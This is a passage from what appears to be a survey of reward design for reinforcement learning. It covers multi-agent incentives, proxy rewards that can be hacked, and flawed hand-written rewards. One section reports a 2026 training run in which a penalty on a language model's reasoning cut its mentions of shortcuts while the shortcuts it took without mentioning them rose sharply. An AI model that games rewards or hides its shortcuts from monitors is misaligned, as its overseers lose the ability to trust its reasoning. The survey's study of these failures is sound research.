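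The main test was a layout of the cooking game Overcooked in which a counter separates two chefs. One passes ingredients across the counter and the other cooks. Delivering a soup with three onions earns a reward of 20, and delivering any other soup earns nothing. The game's built-in bonuses give 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot and 5 for picking up any cooked soup. The chefs exploited the second bonus. In 150 test episodes, they delivered 407 soups, none of which earned the delivery reward, and 386 of them contained only one onion.

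GPT-6.1 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, revised these bonuses in steps. Penalising worthless soups stopped the exploitation, but the chefs then delivered nothing. When the model also gave both chefs credit for useful ingredients, the return rose to 110.7 in a development run. It rose to 128.7 when the model also credited the supplier for each finished soup.

Urgun and Gungor then trained new teams on the final reward. The table compares that reward with others in this kitchen, in a second kitchen where each chef can work alone, and in a foraging task where two agents must collect each item together.

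| Reward | Separated kitchen | Second kitchen | Foraging (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Written by hand | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
| Eureka-style search | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
| Language model without the measurements | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| Language model with the measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

Using the measurements gave the best results in all three, but the averages are over five runs and each search ran only once. In the separated kitchen, the lead over the hand-written reward could be due to chance, and after twice as much training the lead over the Eureka-style search shrank to 4.9 (168.0 against 163.1). People also designed the measurements for each task, which gave the model a strong hint about what might be wrong.

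Urgun and Gungor also tested how dividing credit between teammates affects the return. Under the final reward, placing an ingredient in the pot gave 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. They changed this to 6 for the cook and nothing for the supplier, keeping the team's total the same. The return fell by 67.7, to 0.4. The supplier had largely stopped passing ingredients, and useful placements dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The hand-written reward failed in the same way when only the acting chef received its bonuses.

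The effect depends on the learning algorithm. These agents each learned from their own rewards, whereas many team algorithms train every agent on the sum of all the rewards. For those algorithms, the two versions would be identical.

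## Incentives for self-interested agents

The designer of a team can give each member whatever reward works best. Drivers, households and rival companies already have their own goals, so a designer can only change their behavior by adding incentives such as payments, tolls or fines. Payments cost money, and each agent's response also depends on what the other agents do.

Economists model this situation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and one or more followers respond. The leader here is the designer, who announces incentives $x$. Follower $i$ then maximises its own reward plus its incentive, $R_i + x_i$. Write $E(x)$ for the set of Nash equilibria that the followers might reach, $J(\pi)$ for the expected objective return when they use the policies $\pi$, and $C(x,\pi)$ for the cost of the incentives. The designer's problem is

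$$\max_{x}\; J(\pi) - C(x,\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi \in E(x)$$

With a single follower, $E(x)$ contains that follower's optimal policies, and this is the bilevel problem of single-agent reward design with a cost added.

### Paying two boats to fish less

Suppose two boats share a fishing ground, and each can hold back or overfish. The table shows what the catch is worth to each boat, with boat 1 first.

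| | Boat 2 holds back | Boat 2 overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Boat 1 holds back | 4, 4 | 1.5, 4.5 |
| Boat 1 overfishes | 4.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two boats share a fishery, and each earns 0.5 more by overfishing, whatever the other does. Both overfish, and their total catch is worth 4 instead of the 8 it would be worth if both held back. If the designer pays each boat 0.6 for holding back, a boat that does so earns 4.6 instead of 4.5 when the other also holds back, and 2.1 instead of 2 when the other overfishes. Both boats then hold back, and the designer pays 1.2 in total to raise the value of the catch by 4.

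A fine of 0.6 for overfishing would have the same effect at no cost, because neither boat would have to pay it. But many designers cannot impose fines. An online shop, for example, cannot fine its customers for not writing reviews.

### Which equilibrium to count on

If the payment is exactly 0.5, a boat earns the same either way, so all four combinations are equilibria. After payments, the designer is left with 7 if both boats hold back, 5.5 if one does and 4 if neither does. The designer's problem as written above does not settle which of these numbers is the score for a payment of 0.5. An optimistic designer assumes that the followers will settle on the equilibrium the designer likes best, and a pessimistic designer prepares for the worst one:

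$$\max_x \max_{\pi \in E(x)} \bigl[J(\pi) - C(x,\pi)\bigr] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_x \min_{\pi \in E(x)} \bigl[J(\pi) - C(x,\pi)\bigr]$$

The optimistic designer pays 0.5 and expects 7. The pessimistic designer pays slightly more but has no best payment, because 0.51 is better than 0.52, 0.501 is better than 0.51, and so on. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, call the optimistic version "strong" and the pessimistic one "weak", while Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, reverse the terms.

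In the boat example, the difference comes from a tie, which a slightly larger payment breaks. The difference can also be large without ties. Suppose the two robots that can meet at either end of a corridor now have different owners, and each robot earns 10 if they meet at the north end, 6 if at the south end and nothing otherwise. Both meeting places are equilibria. A designer who is optimistic about which one the robots will choose sees no need for an incentive, but a pessimistic designer does.

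In this case the designer can remove the worse equilibrium by promising to pay the first robot 6.1 for going north if the second goes south. The first robot then does better by going north whatever the second does, so the second goes north too, and the designer never has to pay. This works only if the robots believe the promise and the second robot works out what the first will do.

### One follower and a limited budget

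Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, study a designer with one follower and a fixed budget for bonuses. In one of their examples, the follower makes two moves, and three of its possible routes have these returns:

| Route | Follower's return | Designer's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |

Without a bonus, the follower takes route 1. With a budget of 1, the designer can offer a bonus of 1 for the last move of route 2. The follower then gets 8 from either route, and the designer's return rises to 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the designer's favour. A budget of 2 would be enough for route 3.

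Ben-Porat and colleagues show that finding the best bonuses is NP-hard even in very simple environments. Suppose the follower lands in one of three places with equal probability and can do the designer a favour in each. The follower loses 6, 5 and 5 by doing these favours, and the designer gains 9, 7 and 7. The designer must announce all the bonuses in advance, and the budget must cover every offer, although the follower will collect at most one. With a budget of 10, the designer should ignore the most valuable favour and offer 5 for each of the other two. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit.

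The paper gives efficient approximate algorithms for two kinds of environment. The first, STAR, is for trees, where each state has only one predecessor but chance may affect every move. The cheapest bonus that makes the follower take action $a$ in state $s$ is exactly what the follower gives up by taking it:

$$x(s,a) = \max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)$$

where $Q$ gives the follower's values without any bonuses. A bonus of this size leaves the follower no better off, so the value of $s$ to the follower stays the same, and so do the prices of actions in earlier states. STAR can therefore work backwards from the ends of the tree. For each state and each amount of budget, in small steps, it computes the best return the designer could still get, trying every action and every division of the remaining budget among the states that might come next. It does at least as well as the best possible design with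 budget $B$ if it may spend $B(1+\alpha)$, where the designer chooses $\alpha$. Halving $\alpha$ makes the computation about eight times as long.

The second algorithm, DFAR, is for deterministic environments with a limited number of steps. Several routes may lead to the same state, and STAR would assign that state a different budget for each route. DFAR instead tests whether the follower's own return from a route is within $B$ of the follower's best, which is true if and only if the designer can induce that route. Working backwards, DFAR lists the pairs of returns possible from each state and drops any pair that another pair beats. It then picks the designer's best pair among those that pass the test. In the table above, no route beats another for both parties, and with a budget of 1 only the first two routes pass.

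DFAR is exact when all rewards are multiples of a small number $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it rounds them, and over $H$ steps it may need $H\varepsilon$ more budget and lose $H\varepsilon$ of the designer's return. In 10,000 random environments with five layers of ten states, its results approached the optimum as $\varepsilon$ shrank. The follower's and designer's rewards were independent in these environments, so their interests did not systematically conflict. A budget probably achieves less when they do.

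Both algorithms assume a follower that plans perfectly, so two almost identical bonuses can have very different effects, as payments of 0.49 and 0.51 do for the boats. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that Yu and Ho made the problem continuous by assuming a follower with bounded rationality instead.

### Simulating a crowd

With many followers, the designer must also predict how they will react to each other. In the earlier example, ten drivers choose between road A, which takes as many minutes as it has drivers, and road B, which always takes 12 minutes. These drivers care only about their own time, so the designer cannot give them difference rewards, but a flat toll on road A can split them between the roads in the same way. The table gives the toll in minutes, as the extra travel time a driver would accept to avoid it.

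| Toll on A | Drivers on A | Total driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 9 | 93 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 84 |
| 8.5 | 3 | 93 |

A designer who could simulate the drivers would need only the first and last columns to find a good toll. Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, apply this idea to Markov games:

1. The designer chooses parameters $w$ for a function that adds a toll or bonus to each agent's reward, depending on the state and the agents' actions.
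2. In a simulator, the agents learn by multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each one maximises its own modified reward, until their policies settle at an equilibrium.
3. The designer scores the outcome by the objective, minus a multiple of the total payments.
4. Bayesian optimisation picks the next $w$. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, which predicts a score and an uncertainty for every $w$, and selects the $w$ with the largest expected improvement.
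5. The agents learn again with the new $w$. After a fixed number of rounds, the designer uses the result in the real system.

The designer waits for the agents to finish learning before changing the incentives, because changing them during learning would keep altering the game the agents were trying to learn. Each score therefore requires a full run of learning, so Mguni and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which needs relatively few scores.

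The theory covers Markov potential games. In such a game there is a single function $\Phi$ that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. The agents then behave as if they were all maximising $\Phi$, and several learning algorithms are known to converge. With $n$ drivers on road A, for example, $\Phi$ is minus

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + 12\,(10-n)$$

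A driver who moves from B to A and becomes the $n$th driver there changes both $\Phi$ and their own driving time by $n - 12$. Without a toll, the drivers minimise $\Phi$ at $n = 10$, but the total driving time is lowest at $n = 6$. A toll changes $\Phi$ and therefore the number of drivers on each road.

Mguni and colleagues also argue that the equilibria change continuously with $w$, so that similar incentives get similar scores and the search can use earlier results. This is not true of every potential game. The fishing game is a potential game, with $\Phi$ equal to 0.5 times the number of boats that overfish, but its equilibrium jumps when the payment passes 0.5. The argument is more plausible for their traffic tests, in which each agent can divide its traffic among several roads in any proportion.

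One of these tests used Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes every journey slower because each driver gains by using it. The search found a toll on the extra road that spread the traffic evenly. Another test used part of London's road network, with eight junctions and 13 roads. After 150 rounds, the search had settled on tolls for three of the roads, and the agents' total welfare was much higher than without tolls. If every round took the 6,000 learning iterations shown for the final comparison, the whole search took 900,000 iterations.

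The economic test had 2,000 agents, comparable to freelance taxi drivers, who wanted to be near a popular spot but away from crowds. The designer wanted a particular distribution of agents across the map. With the learned incentives, the difference between the actual and desired distributions fell almost to zero, and the method also worked when the desired distribution changed over three time steps. Both this test and the London test compared the learned incentives with no incentive. A standard congestion charge might have done nearly as well.

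The method scores each incentive by the equilibrium that the simulated agents happen to reach, rather than by the best or worst possible one. Real drivers might settle on a different equilibrium. Mguni and colleagues also describe a version that considers only reward changes that preserve the equilibria, such as potential-based shaping, and searches for one that leads agents to the best existing equilibrium.

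### Payments that depend on history

A toll that depends only on where an agent is now cannot always produce the behaviour the designer wants. Najib and Perelli use reward machines, which are automata that reward agents based on what has happened so far. In their example, a robot should repeatedly carry goods from a depot to a destination through the left corridor, because the right one is under maintenance. The designer gains 1 when the robot passes through the left corridor and 2 when it reaches the destination. The robot is indifferent, so in the worst case it moves back and forth between the depot and the right corridor, and the designer gains nothing.

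A payment of 1 on arrival would not be enough, since the robot could also earn it through the right corridor. The designer would then keep $(2-1)/3$, or a third per step. A machine that records the route can pay only for deliveries through the left corridor, so the designer keeps $(1+2-1)/3$, or two thirds per step. If the machine pays for every second such delivery, the designer keeps 5/6 per step, and if it pays for every $k$th, $1 - 1/(3k)$. There is no best machine, because a larger $k$ is always better.

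This assumes a robot that cares only about its average payment over an endless future. Such a robot would prefer one payment every thousand deliveries to none. With payments this rare, a learning agent would find it very hard to work out what it had been paid for.

To find a good machine, Najib and Perelli turn the designer into an extra player whose moves are payments, with a cap on the total per step. They then use binary search to find the best or worst equilibrium of the enlarged game, checking at each stage whether some equilibrium gives the designer a return within a given range. Since an exact optimum may not exist, they approximate the optimal value to any chosen precision. The pessimistic version is NP-hard and the optimistic one is coNP-hard, so no known algorithm solves either efficiently in all cases.

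Payments can also eliminate bad equilibria. In one proof, the designer pays two players so that one wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ. No pair of deterministic strategies is then stable, so the bad outcome is no longer an equilibrium. This solution depends on the assumption that players don't choose at random, because if they could, they would still have an equilibrium there.

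### Agents that reward one another

The boats could also manage without a designer. If each paid the other 0.6 for holding back, the payments would cancel out and each would earn 4 instead of 2. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) introduces LIO, an agent that learns to give other agents such incentives. It has a network that takes their actions as input and outputs a reward for each of them.

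A payment benefits the giver only after the recipient has learned to respond to it, so an agent that treated giving as one more action would see little immediate benefit. LIO instead calculates how the payment will change the recipient's next policy update, and how that update will affect the giver's return. LIRPG uses the same calculation for a single agent, but in LIO the reward comes from one agent and the policy belongs to another. The simplest form of LIO requires the giver to know the other agents' parameters and gradients, and a later version estimates them from behaviour.

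Ordinary learning agents treat other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is a mistake while the other agents are learning.

### Gradients through an equilibrium

Bayesian optimisation becomes difficult when an incentive has thousands of parameters. Using gradients would allow larger designs, but requires working out how an equilibrium changes with the incentives. Three recent methods do this under different restrictions.

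Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, consider large populations of interchangeable agents. They replace the individual agents with the share of the population in each state, so the size of the calculation no longer depends on the number of agents, $N$. Because one agent hardly affects these shares, an equilibrium is a policy that is a best response to the shares that result when everyone follows it. They prove that the approximation error is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the constant factor can grow exponentially with the number of time steps.

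The AMID algorithm computes an equilibrium by repeatedly shifting probability towards actions with higher values, with an entropy bonus. It then works backwards through all these updates to get the gradient. With 400 updates, it can store about 20 and recompute the rest when needed. In an auction with 25 rounds, computing one gradient took 826 MiB of memory, compared with 16,960 MiB for standard software.

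Corecco and colleagues used AMID to set prices for places on a crowded beach and to design auctions with a network of about 200,000 parameters. The auctions raised more revenue than first-price auctions, in which winners pay what they bid, and more than auctions found by gradient-free search. With about 100 simulated bidders, the revenue was already close to the prediction for an infinite population. AMID does not address multiple equilibria, so its gradient applies to whichever equilibrium the updates approach.

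Zheng, King and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, avoid this ambiguity for two followers with opposite interests. They prove that an entropy bonus for each player leaves exactly one equilibrium. Their method, PANDA, measures how far a pair of policies is from it. If $V(\phi,\psi)$ is what the first player loses and the second gains, the distance is

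$$g(\phi,\psi) = \max_{\psi'} V(\phi,\psi') - \min_{\phi'} V(\phi',\psi)$$

which is zero only at the equilibrium. Suppose two players each show a coin, and the second wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If the first shows heads 70% of the time and the second 50%, then, leaving out the entropy bonuses, the second could win 0.4 per round by always showing heads and the first cannot improve, so $g = 0.4$. PANDA is a penalty method that adds a large multiple of $g$ to the designer's loss and follows the gradient of the total.

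PANDA needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples to reduce the squared gradient to about $\varepsilon$. This matches the 2025 bound for one agent but is higher than the best bounds from 2026. In a zero-sum game, anything the designer adds to one player's reward is subtracted from the other's, so PANDA could not reward both fishing boats for holding back.

In the setting Wei and colleagues study, each follower solves its own MDP and does not affect the others, but the designer's reward depends on what they do together. In their example, the designer can pay follower 1 to give up a goal worth 1 and follower 2 to give up a goal worth 2. The designer gains 5 if one agrees and 6 if both do.

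| Payment to follower 1 | Payment to follower 2 | Designer's gain after payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

Paying only follower 1 is best, but all four designs are local optima. Wei and colleagues prove that their gradient method converges to a local optimum under the optimistic assumption about ties. The proof uses a PL condition, which softmax policies can satisfy only if their parameters stay bounded.

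In their experiment, the designer's final score depended heavily on the robots' initial policies. Two robots moved through a six-by-six grid, and the designer paid them to visit goals they liked less. All three runs began with payments of 2 to each robot, but the initial policies differed. The designer's final score was 8.94 when the policies initially favoured the designer, 1.75 when only one robot was likely to visit the goal it liked less, and 0.07 when both robots started from their own best responses. The last case is the most natural starting point for a designer dealing with existing agents.

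### Learning what the agents want

A designer who does not know the agents' preferences can try to infer them from their responses. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, do this in a repeated game in which each agent chooses a quantity, such as how much electricity to use. Suppose a household's marginal cost of using $x$ units is $ax - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are unknown, and the designer charges $p$ per unit. The household uses electricity until

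$$ax - b + p = 0$$

so every charge gives the designer one equation. If the household uses 5 units when $p = 0$ and 4 units when $p = 2$, then $a = 2$ and $b = 10$. To reduce its use to 3 units, the designer should charge 4.

With noisy observations, two charges are not enough. The algorithm of Vasileiou and colleagues sets random charges when it has too little information, and otherwise sets the charges that are best under its current estimates. With their preferred setting, the squared error of the estimates shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-0.5}$ after $t$ rounds. The regret, which is the sum of the squared differences between the actual and the lowest possible social cost, grows no faster than $t^{0.5}\log t$. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls about sevenfold between round 10,000 and round 1,000,000. More frequent random charges would improve the estimates but increase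 the regret. The proof assumes that the agents have a unique equilibrium and reach it in every round.

The methods differ in what they require the designer to know and in how they model the followers:

| Work | What the designer must know | How the followers behave |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porat and colleagues | The follower's reward and environment | One follower plans perfectly |
| Mguni and colleagues | The agents' own rewards, or a good estimate, and a simulator | They learn in simulation; the real agents are at equilibrium by assumption |
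| Najib and Perelli | The whole game and every player's reward | At equilibrium by assumption |
| *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* | The other agents' parameters, or estimates of them | They learn |
| Corecco and colleagues | The agents' rewards and how the population changes | At an equilibrium that the algorithm computes |
| Zheng and colleagues (PANDA) | How incentives enter the reward, and samples of play | At a unique equilibrium, which the algorithm approaches by policy gradient |
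| Wei and colleagues | Each follower's MDP | Each plans perfectly and breaks ties in the designer's favour |
| Vasileiou and colleagues | The general form of the agents' costs | At a unique equilibrium in every round, by assumption |

The last assumption matters because agents may have a reason to mislead a designer who learns from them. A household that understood the method could use 3 units instead of 4 when the charge was 2. The designer would then infer that $a = 1$ and $b = 5$ and keep the charge at 2, believing this was enough to hold consumption at 3 units. The household could then go back to using 4.

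## When the designer's stated objective is wrong

All the methods described so far assume the designer's objective is correct. If it omits something the designer cares about, a better solver can produce a worse result.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns an objective reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers. The designer considers a damaged parcel as bad as three deliveries are good, but left damage out of the objective. The robot learns slowly, so the solver tries adding a time penalty, which teaches the robot to hurry.

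| Time penalty | Deliveries per hour (objective return) | Damaged parcels per hour | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Small | 30 | 1 | 27 |
| Medium | 36 | 4 | 24 |
| Large | 40 | 10 | 10 |

A solver that tries only the first two rewards picks the small penalty, and the designer gets 27. A solver that tries all four picks the large penalty, and the designer gets 10, half of what the objective reward would have given. The guarantee that an optimal reward does at least as well as the objective reward still holds, since 40 is more than 20, but it covers only the objective return.

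### When a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the stated reward a proxy for the true one. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

When an agent moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, its proxy return rises but its true return falls. In the warehouse, this happens when the solver moves from the small penalty to the large one.

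In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. Each of the first two columns gives the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen alone |

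Even the first proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic has a higher proxy return than one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time (1 against 0.5), but a lower true return (1 against 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any finite environment where the agent may use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not remove this limit. But if the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward in a non-trivial way.

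This definition is strict because it counts policies that training would never find, such as one that solves climate change when the agent is learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may also be harmless in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

Most useful guidance rewards are hackable by this definition too, including the penalty on fish in Fish-or-Bait. Sorg's approach allows for this by judging the finished agent on the objective reward. When rewards are learned from people, Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. But the validation has to check more than the stated objective. In the warehouse, validating against that objective would only confirm that the large penalty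 was best.

### A penalty on written reasoning

In a recent case from Google, a penalty measured the wrong thing. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a small training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a language model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The run did not contribute to any production model.

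Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Mentions stayed about constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

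A designer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working.

### How people write rewards

Published rewards for self-driving cars suggest that flawed objectives are common. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 19 papers from respected venues and examined ten of them closely, usually with help from their authors. In 13 of the 19, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes. Eight of those 13 were examined closely, and none of the eight explicitly separated the hints from the true objective. In optimal reward design terms, these eight had a guidance reward but no separate objective reward to test it against.

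For nine of the ten papers, Knox and colleagues could compare the return when a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return when it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return.

They also calculated how often a car could crash under each reward before driving scored worse than staying parked. Suppose a completed 10 km trip is worth 100, a trip that ends in a crash halfway is worth −100, and staying parked is worth 0. Driving then breaks even with staying parked at one crash per completed trip, or one every 15 km. To raise the break-even point to a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to make a crash worth about −10 million. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

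These figures call for some caution. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The calculations also leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. If the crash penalty is very large, an inexperienced agent can learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

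All eight groups that described their design process had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the agent drove acceptably. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how this process affects the reward. They used a version of the Hungry-Thirsty grid in which an agent lives for 200 steps and should be fed for as many of them as possible. Each of their 5,196 candidate rewards gave one of nine values to each combination of hunger and thirst. They trained ten Q-learners on each reward for 2,000 episodes, then changed the discount factor or learning rate and repeated the training. They tested deep learning algorithms on only 107 rewards, all written by people.

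The table shows how well the ranking of rewards for one agent matched the ranking for another. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation.

| Agents compared | Rewards tested | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
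| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and DDQN (a deep form of Q-learning) | 107 | −0.04 |

Some of the disagreement must be noise, because an average over ten runs is not very precise. But Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents with this reward were not hungry for about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.8, and for about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

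We would expect this from Sorg's work, since the best guidance reward depends on the agent. It becomes a problem when researchers treat the tuned reward as the task itself and use it to compare algorithms, because the comparison favours the algorithm they tuned it for. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

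They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. The available algorithms could learn from the task's own reward, but 97% of the participants added to it. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards had an optimal policy that did the task properly, compared with only 47% when the corners were opposite.

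The usual mistake was to rate how good each situation was and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Each step there earns 0.3, while an agent that sets out for food nine steps away has only about a 39% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty again.

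Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted. This means that a reward they had rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Because one algorithm was enough, participants could fairly easily be classed as overfitting, and the study covered only one small task.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

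If designers make such mistakes, an agent could treat its reward as a clue to what the designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) start from the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues but treat the designer, rather than the agent, as limited. They assume that the designer chose a reward that works well in the environments the designer had in mind, but that may be a poor guide to what the designer wants in others.

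Let a reward be a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Write $\tilde w$ for the stated weights, $\tilde M$ for the training environment, and $\tilde\phi$ for the average feature totals of an agent that follows the stated reward there. The probability that the true weights are $w$ is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

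$P(w)$ is the agent's initial belief, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The numerator is large if the behaviour in training was good according to $w$. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same quantity over every reward the designer could have stated, so the behaviour has to be good compared with what the other rewards would have produced.

Suppose a designer can choose between only two rewards, one that leads a robot around a lawn and one that leads it across. A designer who wants to protect the lawn values going around at 1 and going across at 0, and one who wants speed values them at 0 and 1. With $\beta = 2$, the first designer would state the "around" reward with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88, and the second with probability 0.12. If the robot initially considers both designers equally likely, receiving the "around" reward should make it 88% confident that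 its designer wants to protect the lawn. But if the training map has no lava, a designer who fears lava and one who doesn't would make the same choices, so the robot learns nothing about whether its designer fears lava.

The agent then has to act on its uncertainty. Planning with the average of the possible weights would ignore it. If the weight on lava might be 5, 0 or −5, the average is 0 and the agent drives straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights $w_i$ and choose the path $\xi$ that does best when each step counts at its worst:

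$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i \; w_i^\top \phi(s)$$

where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$. The agent now treats lava as worth −5 and takes any detour that costs less. "Worst" needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change the cautious plan. In a preliminary comparison, the average features from the training environment worked best.

They tested the method in a grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. There were three kinds of test:

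- The robot had a feature for lava, but the designer had never needed to set its weight.
- The robot had two sensors that agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- The robot had no feature for lava and saw each cell only as 50 noisy numbers. The designer had fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target cells.

In all three tests, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. A variant of the third test was much harder for both robots. In that variant, the designer trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and based the reward on those labels, so the classifier could mislabel lava as the target.

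Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss several limits of their method. A cautious robot avoids all unfamiliar things, including good ones such as a giant pot of gold, so they suggest that it also ask the designer questions. The calculation requires solving many planning problems, which is slow in large environments. The true reward must also be close to a weighted sum of the features.

The method also uses a simple model of the designer, which allows for random errors but not systematic ones. The study by Booth and colleagues partly supports this model, since most participants' rewards worked in the easier layouts and fewer worked in the hardest. But many of the 30 participants made the same mistake of rating situations one at a time, and five submitted rewards that failed even in the easier layouts.

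Inverse reward design would not have stopped the warehouse robot from damaging parcels. The method protects against things missing from the training environment, but the robot damaged parcels in the environment the reward was designed for. An agent that assumed the designer had chosen the reward well would take the damage as evidence that the designer did not mind it.

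## The methods classified, and the combinations little studied

Other authors have sorted this literature by different questions. Sorg's three families (reward shaping, intrinsic motivation, and exploration bonuses with proofs) follow research traditions, and Sorg identifies a gap in each. The guarantee for potential-based shaping does not take the agent's limits into account, so it does not cover an agent that cannot reach the optimal policy. Curiosity bonuses, a form of intrinsic motivation, often suit the agent. In 1990, for example, Richard Sutton gave an agent a bonus for actions it had not tried recently, because its model assumed a world that never changed. But most of this work did not state the designer's goal separately from the agent's, so it had no common way to judge whether a bonus was good. The proofs for exploration bonuses assume that the agent has enough computing power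 to plan optimally.

A reward from any of these families could solve some optimal reward problem, but a designer cannot learn from the families how to find it. Sorg discusses them only for single agents.

Grunitzki and colleagues list four limitations of earlier methods but do not classify the methods. The designer must choose the reward's features in advance, each method suits either one agent or several but not both, the multi-agent methods scale poorly, and the standard problem ignores the effort agents spend on learning. They also note that their own search needs no model of the environment, whereas Liu and colleagues' method does. Their list omits the solver's effort and agents that have their own rewards.

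*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) reviews 55 papers, nearly all with experiments. Its headings mix algorithms, purposes and types of reward. It puts both PGRD and LIRPG under "policy gradient methods", although PGRD's agent plans and LIRPG's learns. The heading "plan based methods" is misleading for a reader interested in planning agents, because in the main example a separate program works out a plan and a learning agent gets extra reward for following it.

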